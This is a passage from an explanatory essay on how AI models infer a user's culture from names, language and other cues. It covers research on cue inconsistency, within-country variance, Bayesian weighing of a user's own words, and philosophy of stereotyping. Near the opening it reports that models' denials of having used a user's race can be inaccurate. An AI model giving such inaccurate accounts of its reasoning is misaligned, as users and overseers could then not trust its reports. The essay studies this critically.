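If the denials were accurate, the last two columns should match. Across all seven models, the gap for Black users was about 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points for neighbourhoods and at most 2 points for universities. These gaps are much smaller than the effect of stating a race, and GPT-4o mini's university recommendations showed almost no gap. But they mean that a user can't rely on the model's account of what it considered. The model writes its second answer from the text of the conversation, and may have no way to tell what produced the first. If Mei asked an assistant whether it had assumed she was Chinese, it could say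 no and be wrong.

### Writing in a language or answering as its speaker

Language is a stronger cue than a name, and it changes much more of the message. In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Lu, Song and Zhang gave GPT the same psychological measures in Chinese and in English. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent, giving more weight to relationships and less to the individual. They also found that telling GPT to take the role of a Chinese person could shift these tendencies. The difference is in the direction cultural psychologists would expect for China and the United States, but that doesn't make it useful to a particular person. Many people who write in Chinese would want the decision-first answer to Mei's question.

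A developer who wants culturally appropriate advice in English might use the role instruction, which tells the model to answer as a native speaker of the user's language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this gives the same advice as using that language. They collected 600 questions like Mei's from an online forum about interpersonal problems, with equal numbers about work, friends, relationships and family.

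One study compared two procedures in 12 languages other than English. In the first, researchers translated the question, had the model answer in that language and translated the answer back into English. In the second, the model received the English question and answered in English as a "native speaker" of the language. The eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were the most recent set in any of these experiments.

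Won and Hu used a dictionary-based program to count types of words in the answers, such as those expressing friendliness or conflict. They also had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as formality, concreteness and attention to the other person's feelings. In a separate task, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise.

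The two procedures produced different advice. Answers from the "native speaker" contained more friendly and positive words, but they were less concrete and dealt less with the feelings and relationships involved. They also gave less help with solving the problem and planning what to do. When the models had to choose an action, the role instruction made them favour confrontation over the less direct approaches.

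One question was about a boyfriend who always responds to criticism by saying he didn't mean to. GPT-5.5's answer in Korean included a wish that he would not take the feedback as an attack. When answering as a native Korean speaker, it told him to take responsibility and warned that otherwise they were "not solving anything". In the separate choice task, the model chose the less direct approach in Korean and confrontation as the native speaker.

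In this example, the role instruction didn't exaggerate a stereotype of deferential East Asians. But the example doesn't show that the answer in Korean was more authentic. Won and Hu warn that their results are evidence about ways of prompting models, not about real language communities. They would need speakers of each language to judge which advice was better. Translation could also explain part of the difference, since only one procedure translated the question and the answer, and a translator can make a text more formal or polite.

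The design can't classify this difference either, but the difference does show that "answer for a Chinese user" is not a single well-defined setting. A developer could take Mei's name as a sign that she is Chinese and tell the model to answer as a native Chinese speaker. Her English question might then get different advice than it would have in Chinese, and perhaps neither would suit her. Other comparisons don't settle which procedure is better. Earlier research cited by Weeber and colleagues found that asking a model to consider a country's perspective brought its answers closer to those of the country's population than writing in the country's language did. But Won and Hu cite a study based on values surveys that found only limited gains from this kind of prompting.

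### When cues for the same group disagree

All these experiments choose a cue to stand for a group. Two papers from January 2026 tested how much the choice of cue matters, using American categories of race, gender and age rather than national cultures.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* used 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for medical, legal or salary advice. In one, a user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. The researchers selected questions whose correct answers don't depend on the user's race or gender, so a difference between groups could not count as useful adaptation. They signalled that a user was Black through first names, African American English, earlier conversations with real users, or a note stating the user's race. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models.

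The type of cue affected how a model's answers changed more than the race it was supposed to signal. For each question, researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without any cue. They then correlated these changes across questions, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was about 0.66 between different cues for the same race, and about 0.98 between the same type of cue for different races. So a typically Black name and a typically white name changed the answers in almost the same way, while a Black name and African American English often changed them differently.

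Whether the answers favoured Black or white users also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users, by margins unlikely to be chance. The same happened for gender. A tester who used only one cue would have found a different direction for the racial difference than the majority of cues showed 32.4% of the time.

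Some cues barely help a model infer a user's race. When asked to guess, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time if a note stated their race, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list used, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. But a cue can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't infer race from it. The open model OLMo 2 never identified users of African American English as Black, yet the dialect produced larger differences in its answers than in any other model's. It may have been responding to unfamiliar grammar. How hard a message was to read predicted the answers in all nine combinations, while the model's guess about race predicted them in seven.

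These group differences are undesirable because race should not affect whether someone sees a doctor. The design still can't show how much of the difference came from stereotyping and how much from the form of the text. The distinction may hardly matter to a user who gets worse advice, but it matters to a developer, who might remove the model's guess about race and find that people who write in African American English still get different answers.

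Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between their six types of cue. This doesn't contradict the other study, because they correlated the answers themselves, while the other study correlated the changes that cues caused. Most of an answer depends on the question. For example, a model will probably send a user with chest pain to a doctor, but not a user with a paper cut, whatever culture it presumes. This raises the correlation between answers given under different cues, even when the cues push a few of those answers in different directions.

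Weeber and colleagues also found that which groups received significantly different answers depended on the cue. When the cue was earlier conversations with real users, such differences appeared in nine combinations of a task and an attribute. Another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine, and it was a different cue each time. One task used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, with accuracy measured as agreement with the forum's verdict. Earlier conversations tended to raise accuracy for Black users and lower it for white users, while stating the user's race had the opposite effect. Adding any cue could lower accuracy, by up to seven percentage points.

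That last result is relevant to Mei's question, which is also about a dispute between two people. Extra information about her could make a model's judgement worse without making it better suited to her culture.

### What a name can and cannot show

Weeber and colleagues found that names in the instructions before the conversation made almost no significant difference to a model's answers, but Pawar and colleagues put names in the same place and found large effects. The kinds of questions they asked probably explain much of this difference. A model has an obvious way to use a Korean name when asked for a recipe, but not when asked a yes-or-no question about overtime pay. Pawar and colleagues also compared names from 30 countries, which may be easier for a model to link to a culture than names typical of an American racial group.

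Large effects of names on answers about food and clothing don't show that names have large effects on advice about families. A model may also respond to a user's dialect, language or earlier statements, so a test that finds no effect of names doesn't show that the model ignores the user's background. Tests with synthetic profiles can also overstate differences between groups, since a field study of real accounts found smaller differences than those tests had.

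*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions* recommends testing several cues that people actually use and reporting the result for each instead of averaging them. In Mei's case, one test would swap her name for "Emma". Others could put the question in Chinese, add an earlier conversation about visiting her grandmother in Chengdu, or have her say that she grew up in Leeds. A model might pass the name test and still coach her to win her father's permission after reading about her grandmother.

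## How much does a person's culture say about that person?

Even if an assistant correctly works out where Mei comes from, it still has to infer what she wants from what is common among people with her background. The more those people differ from one another, the riskier that inference is. Psychologists and management researchers have been measuring these differences for decades.

### Variation between and within countries

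A survey might ask how much weight a grown child should give to a parent's wishes, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose three people in one country answer 4, 6 and 8, and three in another answer 2, 4 and 6. The first country's average is higher, at 6 compared with 4, but answers also vary within each country. The person who answered 6 in the second country gives more weight to a parent's wishes than the person who answered 4 in the first.

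Researchers separate the two kinds of difference using the variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean:

share between countries = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

In the example, each country's average is 1 point from the overall mean of 5, so the variance between countries is 1. The variance within each country is about 2.7. Differences between countries therefore account for 1 ÷ 3.7, or about 27%, of the total variance. This share would be 100% if everyone within each country gave the same answer, and zero if all countries had the same average.

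In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) used 558 studies to calculate how much of the variance in cultural values lies between countries. All the studies used questionnaires in the tradition of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist whose 1980 book compared countries on four sets of values: individualism, acceptance of unequal power, preference for competition over care, and discomfort with uncertainty. Only about 16% to 21% of the variance lay between countries, and the rest lay within them.

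Other estimates are lower still. According to *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), Hofstede acknowledged that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in his data, and a 2002 analysis of research on individualism and collectivism put country's share at 1.2%.

The estimates differ partly because they describe different things. Each data point in the analysis by Taras and colleagues is the average of a whole sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers, and averaging cancels out much of the difference between individuals. If country accounted for 5% of the variance among individuals, and researchers compared the averages of random samples of 100 people, country would appear to account for 84%. Taras and colleagues found far less than that because their samples weren't random, and students in a country can differ a good deal from managers there. Their figure therefore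 shows that groups within a country vary widely, but country may well account for less than 20% of the variance among individuals. Hofstede's 4.2% is probably too low, because people answer survey questions a little differently from one day to the next, and that noise counts as variation within countries.

Even if country explains 20% of the variance in answers, knowing a person's country helps little in predicting that person's answer. The other 80% of the variance remains, and the typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by only about 11% (1 − √0.8). An assistant whose guesses were typically off by 2 points on the 10-point scale would now be off by about 1.8.

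### Which values differ most

Country is more informative about some values than others. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three sets of surveys with about 169,000 respondents in total. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, and the others used representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries worldwide. Across countries, people agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most, and country accounted for a little over 10% of the variance in values on average. Values linked to autonomy, relationships and competence ranked high nearly everywhere.

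Conformity was the only kind of value that looked like a good candidate for something members of a country share. In Schwartz's scheme, conformity includes obedience and honouring one's parents, so knowing a person's country may help more with Mei's question than with most questions of value.

*Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) compared a much wider range of topics. It used answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries to 243 questions from the World Values Survey. On average, country accounted for 31% of the variance in views on sexuality and 26% in views on religion, but less than 10% in views on which qualities children should have. It did not account for more than half of the variance on any question.

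The table applies the same calculation as before to each estimate.

| Estimate | Share of variance between countries | Reduction in typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism and collectivism, as reported in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Hofstede's own survey | 4.2% | 2% |
| Values on average, Fischer and Schwartz | A little over 10% | About 5% |
| Hofstede's four sets of values, Taras and colleagues | 16–21% | 8–11% |
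| Religion, Palikot and colleagues | 26% | 14% |
| Sexuality, Palikot and colleagues | 31% | 17% |

A share can be low because people within each country disagree, or because people everywhere agree. Palikot and colleagues found that the importance of family hardly varied by country, since almost everyone considers family important. A model that inferred from Mei's name that she cares about her family would probably be right, but it would probably be right about Emma too. The two readings of her message differ over how much say a father should have, and the evidence on that is mixed. An earlier study of 30 countries, which Palikot and colleagues cite, found that family roles and living arrangements were among the things that varied most between countries. But its participants were mostly college students, who may not be typical of their countries.

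Averages across dozens of countries also don't show how much any two of them differ culturally. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) measured these differences using answers from the World Values Survey and an adapted version of the fixation index, which geneticists use to compare populations. They focused on cultural distance from the United States because American participants dominate psychological research.

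In its simplest form, the index shows how much less often two people disagree if they come from the same country. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question in one country and 40% do in another of equal size. Two people picked at random from the same country give different answers 42% of the time in the first and 48% in the second, or 45% on average. Two people picked from the combined population differ 49.5% of the time. The index is therefore:

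(49.5 − 45) ÷ 49.5 ≈ 0.09

When two countries differ by 30 percentage points, the difference between them accounts for 9% of the variance, even though the gap looks large on a chart. The other 91% is within the two countries.

Knowing a person's country can still help an assistant choose between two readings, more than one would expect from the 11% figure. If 72% of people hold a view in one country and 28% in the other, the index is about 0.19, close to the figure from Taras and colleagues. An assistant that guessed the majority view in each country would be right about 72% of people, compared with 50% if it didn't know the country. It would still be wrong about more than a quarter of its users.

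### Reading an average as a fact about one person

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a group average as a fact about an individual member. An average can be accurate and still describe hardly anyone in the group. If half a country answered 2 on the question about parents and the other half answered 10, the average would be 6, even though nobody chose 6.

When an assistant has no other information about a person, her country's average may be its best starting estimate. Using the average this way is not fallacious, but treating the estimate as an established fact about her is.

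A pattern that holds between groups can also reverse within them. Suppose that in country A people give a parent's wishes an average weight of 7, and 20% of young adults take jobs abroad. In country B the average is 5, and 5% take jobs abroad. The more deferential country has more people leaving. But within country A, those who leave could average 5 and those who stay 7.5, which still gives 7 overall. A woman from country A who works abroad would then probably be less deferential than her compatriots. Mei has taken a job abroad, so even an accurate average for her country could be misleading about her.

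Replacing country with a better grouping doesn't remove the problem. Taras and colleagues found that seven categories of occupation accounted for about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power, far more than 32 countries and regions did. They suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work-related values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away, though this wouldn't extend to language, food or traditions. In the Quartz article *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country*, Taras goes further, claiming that he could predict a person's cultural values fairly accurately from her income but would probably get them wrong from her nationality.

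His study doesn't support such a confident prediction about one person. The figures for occupation give a reason to doubt that Mei's ancestry is the most informative thing about her. If she is an engineer, that might predict her view of authority at least as well. But these figures are also sample averages, so an assistant that assumed she was independent-minded because she is an engineer would repeat the ecological fallacy and stereotype her by profession.

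### Mei's case in numbers

Some invented numbers show how an assistant could combine information about Mei's group with what she says. Suppose the cues make it 80% likely that she comes from country A. In country A, 70% of people in her position would want the family-first reading, in which she hopes for her father's consent. Elsewhere, 40% would. Before the assistant considers what she has said about her own position, the chance that she wants the family-first reading is:

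0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

If the assistant stopped there, it would help her win her father round. But she also wrote "I have accepted it". Suppose that someone who wants the decision-first reading, and so only needs help telling him, is four times as likely to write this as someone who wants the family-first reading, whichever country she comes from. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how well it accounts for the new evidence:

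(0.64 × 1) ÷ (0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 4) ≈ 0.31

Four words from Mei have lowered the chance of the family-first reading from 64% to 31%. The decision-first reading is now the better guess, despite what the assistant inferred about her group.

The factor of four is a guess, but any factor above about 1.8 would have made the decision-first reading more likely, because the starting odds favored the family-first reading by only 64 to 36. If the words were only 1.5 times as likely from someone who wants the decision-first reading, the family-first reading would still be slightly more likely, at 54%.

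More certainty about her country would make less difference than her own words did.

| What the assistant knows about Mei's country | Chance of the family-first reading from her group alone | Chance after "I have accepted it" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% likely to be country A | 64% | 31% |
| Certainly country A | 70% | 37% |
| Certainly not country A | 40% | 14% |

Her country is still informative, since 37% is well above 14%. But the decision-first reading is the better guess in every row, so inferring her background perfectly would not change which reading the assistant chooses, only how confident it should be.

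Country is a better guide to units of measurement because people in the same country usually use the same ones. Suppose a user comes from either country A, where 99% of people read oven temperatures in Celsius, or country B, where 1% do. The fixation index for these two countries is 0.96, compared with 0.09 for two countries at 70% and 40%. If the user is 80% likely to come from country A, the chance that she wants Celsius is about 79%. Learning her country would raise that to 99% or lower it to 1%. Learning Mei's country would move the estimate only from 64% to 70% or 40%.

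### Migrants and people with more than one culture

These calculations assign each person to one country, so they work poorly for migrants. A French phone number is good evidence that someone's oven shows Celsius, but an American who moved to Paris last month may still think in Fahrenheit.

A name is also a poor match for the data on values. Taras and colleagues recorded the country where respondents lived, whereas a name suggests where someone's ancestors came from. If Mei grew up in Leeds and still lives there, a survey like theirs would count her as British. Even if an assistant correctly inferred from her name that her family came from China, the average it looked up for China would describe people who live there, and she doesn't.

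Emigrants also differ from the people they leave behind. In the example of country A, those who took jobs abroad were less deferential than those who stayed. Emigrants' children may grow up with one set of expectations at home and another at school.

A family's origins can still matter. Economists study migrants to separate the effect of culture from that of institutions. Migrants from different countries who settle in the same place live under the same laws, so if their behaviour still differs in line with their countries of origin, those laws can't explain the difference. But this compares groups of migrants, and inferring something about one woman from her group carries the same risk as before.

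Better probabilities don't solve the problem for bicultural people, who have grown up in two cultures. Suppose a model assigns a 50% chance that Mei is Chinese and a 50% chance that she is British. This treats her as one or the other, when she may be both. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other wanted the family-first reading, the formula would give 55%, but bicultural women don't necessarily fall halfway between the two groups. One woman may defer to her father about marriage but not about work. Another may have argued with her father about independence for so long that she has firmer views on it than most people in either country.

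A designer could add "British with Chinese parents" as a separate background, but would then need evidence about that group, and neither country's average provides it. People within the new group would also differ from one another.

Researchers disagree about whether countries are a sensible unit for studying culture. Taras and colleagues point out that many borders, especially colonial ones, were drawn without regard for the people who lived there. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two adjoining colonies for administrative convenience. They add that in some regions, culture is nearly the same across a border but varies within a country.

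Palikot and colleagues reply that even artificial borders change how people live and think, citing North and South Korea. They repeated their analysis with 7 cultural zones, 791 regions and 3,524 towns and villages in place of countries. The topics that varied most between countries also tended to vary most between these units. This shows that their ranking of topics doesn't depend on national borders, but it doesn't make a country's average a better description of one resident.

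### When a model's picture of a group is wrong

The calculation for Mei assumed that the assistant knew what share of people in country A would want each reading. A language model doesn't have these figures. It has an impression of each group learned from text, and that impression may be inaccurate or may understate how much the group's members differ.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared models' imitations of people with people's own words. The study covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some of the 3,200 participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then told four models, including GPT-4, to answer from the perspective of each group. They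 collected 100 answers for each group from each source.

For several groups, models speaking as a member sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its actual members. A model with an insider's understanding should do the opposite. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. The researchers compared four models' answers on six measures, giving 24 comparisons for each group. The answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons when the models spoke as a white person, and in 18 when they spoke as a person with impaired vision.

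For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it might see the issue differently because it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. The model based the person's politics on the only detail it had about her. In the same way, an assistant with no information about Mei's background except that she is Chinese could attribute her father's disapproval to Chinese tradition.

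Wang and colleagues think this happens because writers rarely state their own identity, so text that mentions a group often comes from people outside it. Authors do sign their work, though, so names can appear alongside their owners' writing. When the researchers replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers often moved closer to what Black participants had said, though not all the way and not in every model. A name may give a model a somewhat better picture of a group than a label does, but that doesn't make the name better evidence about the person.

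Identity mattered much less in another part of the study, which asked people to judge whether messages were offensive or to reword them more positively. Answers differed very little between groups, so knowing someone's race or gender would have barely helped predict their answer. The researchers used only a few messages, and different messages might divide people more.

All four models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure of diversity. The researchers sorted answers into five positions on questions such as how difficult life in America seemed, and 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of them. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers varied as much in meaning as people's.

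Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to training that rewards models for producing the most likely text, and they expect newer models trained the same way to share it. That explanation is doubtful, because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match the full range of what people write, including less common views. Later training to make models helpful and inoffensive may narrow their answers more, as Wang and colleagues suggest for the GPT models. The experiments date from 2023, so they can't show how much flattening remains in current systems. They also tested models playing a member of a group, which is a different task from advising such a person.

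If flattening carries over to advice, it could change the outcome for Mei. Suppose the model estimates that 95% of people in country A would want the family-first reading, when the true figure is 70%. Its starting estimate for Mei rises from 64% to 84%. After it accounts for "I have accepted it" as before, it still puts the family-first reading at 57%, instead of 31%. It then coaches her to win her father's permission because it overestimated how common that preference is in her group, even though it weighed her words correctly.

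*Cultural Authenticity* tested whether three later models emphasize what people consider important in their own culture. It used a survey in which people in nine countries named the artifacts, practices or other attributes that mattered most to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each wrote 425 descriptions of every country's culture. The researchers then had a model sort the content of the survey answers and the descriptions into categories such as cuisine, customs and religious rituals.

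People concentrated on a few categories. On average, 45% of their mentions concerned buildings and other physical spaces, and 14% concerned customs. The models covered the categories much more evenly. GPT-4o and Claude also matched people's priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States, as measured by the fixation index. Gemini showed no such trend, and nine countries are too few to say much about why.

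Values, norms, beliefs and morality made up only 7% of people's mentions, so it is hard to accept the paper's conclusion that models favour what interests tourists over people's deeper values. The wording of the survey question probably encouraged people to name buildings and objects. A long description will also cover more categories than a short survey reply, which could explain some of the evenness in the models' descriptions.

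The three models made nearly the same errors, with correlations of about 0.97, which the researchers take as a sign of a shared bias from similar training data. But each error is the model's figure minus people's figure, so all three sets of errors contain the same human figures, including the very large one for buildings. Any three models that covered every category evenly would have strongly correlated errors, even if they had learned from quite different texts.

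A second model is a poor check on the first. A developer could ask three models what percentage of people in country A would want the family-first reading and get 95% from all three, even if the true figure was 70%.

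## Can an accurate generalization still wrong the person it is applied to?

Suppose an assistant correctly estimates that 70% of women in Mei's position in country A hope for their father's consent, and correctly guesses that Mei comes from there. If it then coaches her on how to persuade her father to consent, it has not relied on a false claim about her group, but many people would still think it had treated her badly. Philosophers have argued for decades about why, usually using examples about waiters, police officers and dinner guests rather than assistants.

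### Must a stereotype be false?

Calling something a stereotype is usually a criticism, often that it is false. *Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (Blum, 2004) defines a stereotype as a false or misleading generalization about a group that people hold in a way that resists evidence. Blum imagines learning as a child that people in the American Midwest are unfriendly, then travelling there, finding them much like anyone else and dropping the belief at once. His belief was an unwarranted generalization, but not a stereotype. A stereotyper would have failed to notice the friendly Midwesterners or would have counted them as exceptions.

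When people cite a statistic to show that a stereotype has a kernel of truth, Blum replies that a difference between groups supports much less than the stereotype implies. Suppose 20% of adults in one country would ask their parents before taking a job, compared with 10% in another. Saying that people in the first country obey their parents would still be misleading, because four in five of them wouldn't ask.

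Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, defines stereotyping much more broadly, as judging someone by her real or apparent membership of a group. By this definition, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store is stereotyping when she expects a person in uniform to help. She harms and disrespects nobody, and her expectation may well be accurate.

In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly adds that many stereotypes are statements like "women are empathetic", which don't include "all" or "most" and can be true even if the group has many exceptions. She also thinks it is dangerous to define stereotypes as false. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that required unmarried American fathers to do more than mothers to pass citizenship to children born abroad. It ruled against a son who had lived with his father in Texas since he was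 six. The majority reasoned that mothers do have a better chance of bonding with a child, so the law did not rest on a stereotype. Justice O'Connor objected in her dissent that a stereotype can have empirical support and hold for most people.

Blum's paper reserves the word "stereotype" for generalizations that are false or misleading, although Beeghly reads him as claiming only that stereotypes are typically false. But Blum wouldn't have to side with the majority, because he says that valid generalizations raise their own moral questions when someone applies them to an individual. So he and Beeghly disagree more about the word than about cases like Mei's. If the assistant's 70% figure is accurate and the assistant lets evidence about Mei override it, the assistant isn't stereotyping her in Blum's sense. It is stereotyping her in Beeghly's sense, which leaves open whether that is wrong. The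 ordinary definition, treating a person as having a group's trait without regard to evidence about her, falls between these because the generalization can be accurate, but not every use of it counts as stereotyping.

An accurate generalization can also make a judgement about one person less accurate. Trakas (2025), in *Introduction to the book symposium*, describes philosopher Katherine Puddifoot's view that several factors determine whether applying a stereotype helps or hinders. Puddifoot rejects the idea that applying a stereotype helps whenever it is accurate and the evidence about the person is ambiguous. Cardiff University's *The Multiple Ways to Criticise Stereotyping* gives one reason why stereotyping can hinder, which is that it can leave people without information about the person they are judging. For example, an assistant that assumed it knew Mei's hopes would not ask about them,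 and she might never mention that her father gave up trying to direct her years ago.

### Evidence of what a person has chosen

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, denies that treating someone as an individual means avoiding generalizations. He thinks it means respecting her autonomy, the capacity to shape her own life through her choices. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People shape their own lives through their choices, and others owe that capacity respect.
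2. Respecting it requires giving reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how a person has used it, and not belittling her ability to choose for herself.
3. Someone who judges a person by her group and disregards such evidence does not meet this requirement.
4. He therefore fails to treat her as an individual, even if the generalization is accurate.

The lost child passes this test. She had no evidence about how the person in uniform had chosen to live, and such evidence wouldn't have mattered to her question. The test therefore has an advantage over the simpler view that all judgement by group membership is wrong, which implies that she acted wrongly.

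When Mei writes "I have accepted it," she is reporting a choice about her own life. An assistant that ignored those words and kept its 64% estimate for the family-first reading would fail Eidelson's test. An assistant that started from the same estimate but lowered it to 31% because of what she wrote would pass, even though it used her group as evidence. A third assistant might consider her words but discount them because it assumes that a daughter from country A can't really have decided such a thing alone. It would be belittling her ability to choose, even though it had considered the evidence.

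The test doesn't have to favour independent daughters, though it may seem to. Suppose Mei had written, "I have never made a big decision without my father's blessing, and I don't want to start now." Deferring to him would then be part of how she had shaped her life. An assistant that urged her to stand up for herself would be disregarding her choices just as much.

Eidelson's account is less useful when a user reveals nothing about her choices. If Mei had asked only, "How do I tell my father about a job abroad?", an assistant that guessed from her name would have had no evidence about her choices to neglect. Some people would still object to the guess. Beeghly accepts that Eidelson avoids absurd verdicts like the one about the child, but concludes that his account can't be a complete theory of wrongful stereotyping.

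In a later book, Eidelson argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it shows disrespect for someone's personhood. If that is right, an assistant that reached its family-first advice by ignoring what Mei said would have wronged her by failing to treat her as an individual, even if the advice happened to suit her.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

The philosopher Rima Basu opens a paper on what people owe each other in their thinking with a case set at a restaurant dinner after a conference. A guest is returning from the restroom when another diner, Jim, mistakes her for a waiter and tries to get her attention. Suppose Jim relied on her race, which most of the staff but few of the guests shared. He was polite, and asking a waiter for water is no insult, so if he owes her an apology, it seems to be for what he believed.

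Jim's belief was false, which makes it easier to criticize. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu considers a harder case. A waiter called Spencer believes that a black diner in his section will tip worse than the white diners, and he cites studies in which black diners tipped less on average. Basu asks her readers to accept Spencer's picture of himself as far as possible, as someone who bears no ill will and hasn't picked his statistics to suit a prejudice. Her argument can be set out like this:

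1. People have a moral claim on what others believe about them, as well as on how others treat them.
2. A belief like Spencer's can violate that claim even if he serves everyone equally well.
3. In an unjust society, the evidence may support some beliefs of this kind.
4. A belief can therefore wrong someone even when the evidence supports it.

Opponents of the first premise think the wrong lies in what people do with their beliefs. Basu describes two police officers who hear at a briefing that 92% of black residents in their neighbourhood have open arrest warrants. Each then sees a black resident and comes to believe that this person has one. On the opponents' view, an officer who walked on would have done nothing wrong. Basu thinks this view is too narrow, because people care what others think of them. But her stated aim is only to make room for the idea that beliefs can wrong people, without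 yet saying which ones do. She asks the reader to grant that Spencer seems to wrong the diner, and a reader who doesn't share that reaction has less reason to accept the rest of her argument.

Another objection is that people can't choose their beliefs at will, so they can't have duties about them. Basu answered at a public discussion that people can control their beliefs indirectly, and that this is enough to make them responsible (Lafayette Student News, 2020). Spencer could, for example, pay attention to how individual diners tip.

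In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Marušić and White (2018) raise a puzzle. Whether a belief would hurt someone has no bearing on whether it is true, so the hurt looks like the wrong kind of reason for giving the belief up. But if the evidence for the belief is poor, that is reason enough to give it up, and the moral objection seems to add nothing. Basu needs a case where the evidence is good and the moral objection still counts against believing, so she makes Spencer as reasonable as she can.

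Basu's argument is hard to apply to Mei. Basu is writing about people's beliefs, and it is disputed whether a language model has any. Researchers have found internal estimates of users' race in small models, but an estimate that never affected a reply might wrong nobody, even if Basu is right about Spencer. It is also not obviously demeaning to think that a woman wants her father's blessing, though Blum's discussion of flattering stereotypes suggests how it could become so. He says that in the United States, the image of Asian Americans as excellent students tends to bring with it the image of them as nerdy. Similarly, "a dutiful Chinese daughter" can suggest a woman who doesn't make her own decisions.

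### Do higher stakes demand more evidence?

A person might believe a friend who says that a cake contains no nuts, and eat a slice. Before offering it to a child with a severe allergy, she would check the label. Some philosophers think that moral stakes affect belief in a similar way, a view known as moral encroachment. Basu (2019), in *Radical moral encroachment*, defends a version of it, and so do Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger. The general argument is:

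1. A belief is justified only if the evidence for it is strong enough.
2. How strong it must be depends partly on the moral cost of getting it wrong.
3. Mistakes about people based on their race or origin can have a high moral cost.
4. Evidence that would justify an ordinary belief may therefore fail to justify one of these.

Bolinger focuses on accepting a claim, which means reasoning as though the alternatives had been ruled out. One of her examples is someone who concludes that a Salvadoran man at a school is a janitor because most of the Salvadorans there are. One such mistake may be small, but when many people rely on the same generalization, their mistakes repeatedly affect members of the same group. Moss extends the idea to opinions about probability. In her view, even the opinion that he is probably a janitor may need better support than a statistic about his group.

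A simple decision rule shows how stakes can raise the bar. Suppose that treating a reading as settled brings a benefit B if the reading is right and a cost C if it is wrong, compared with leaving the question open. Settling on it is worthwhile only if its probability p is high enough:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right guess does good, the assistant can treat a reading as settled when it is more than 50% likely. If a wrong guess does three times as much harm, the reading needs to be more than 75% likely. At that ratio, the assistant's initial 64% would not justify treating the family-first reading as settled. Mei's words lower that probability to 31%, but the decision-first reading is then only 69% likely, which is also too low. And a blunt script that damaged her relationship with her father might do more harm than unwanted advice about winning his consent. The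 decision-first reading would then need stronger evidence than the family-first reading. Raising the standard of evidence protects people from harmful mistakes, and the stereotypical guess isn't always the more harmful one.

In her 2011 work on implicit bias, Tamar Gendler describes a dilemma for people who reject racism but live in a society where race affects who has which job, income or education. They can fail to learn the base rates, meaning how common a trait is in each group, and so make worse predictions, or they can learn them and then spend mental effort controlling the associations that come with them.

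The first drawback, lower accuracy, is easy to calculate in a case like Mei's. Suppose half of the users come from country A, where 70% want the family-first reading, and half from elsewhere, where 40% do. An assistant that knew each user's country and guessed the more common reading there would be right 65% of the time. One that ignored country would always guess the family-first reading and be right 55% of the time. But for users who also write "I have accepted it", the decision-first reading is the better guess in both groups, so ignoring country would cause no extra wrong guesses. The loss of accuracy that Gendler identifies is real, but it can shrink quickly once a person says something about herself.

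Georgi Gardiner rejects moral encroachment. According to Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), a podcast episode about her paper, she argues that people should follow the evidence, and that racist beliefs don't fit it. These beliefs are irrational because they lack support or depend on statistical errors, not because they are immoral. This diagnosis works well for Jim and Spencer as they first appear. Jim overlooked other possible evidence that the woman was a guest, such as her clothes or the table she was walking towards. Spencer's studies compare averages, which don't establish how one diner will tip.

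A defender of encroachment can reply that Spencer might believe only that this diner is somewhat more likely than others to leave a small tip, which could be an accurate use of the statistics. If he still wrongs her, a statistical error can't be the explanation. Moss's version of encroachment is meant to cover cautious beliefs like this one. Gardiner argues in response that such a belief can't be judged apart from the wider understanding that surrounds it. Spencer may deserve criticism for thinking about diners' race at all while taking their orders, or for what he concludes about them from the difference in tips.

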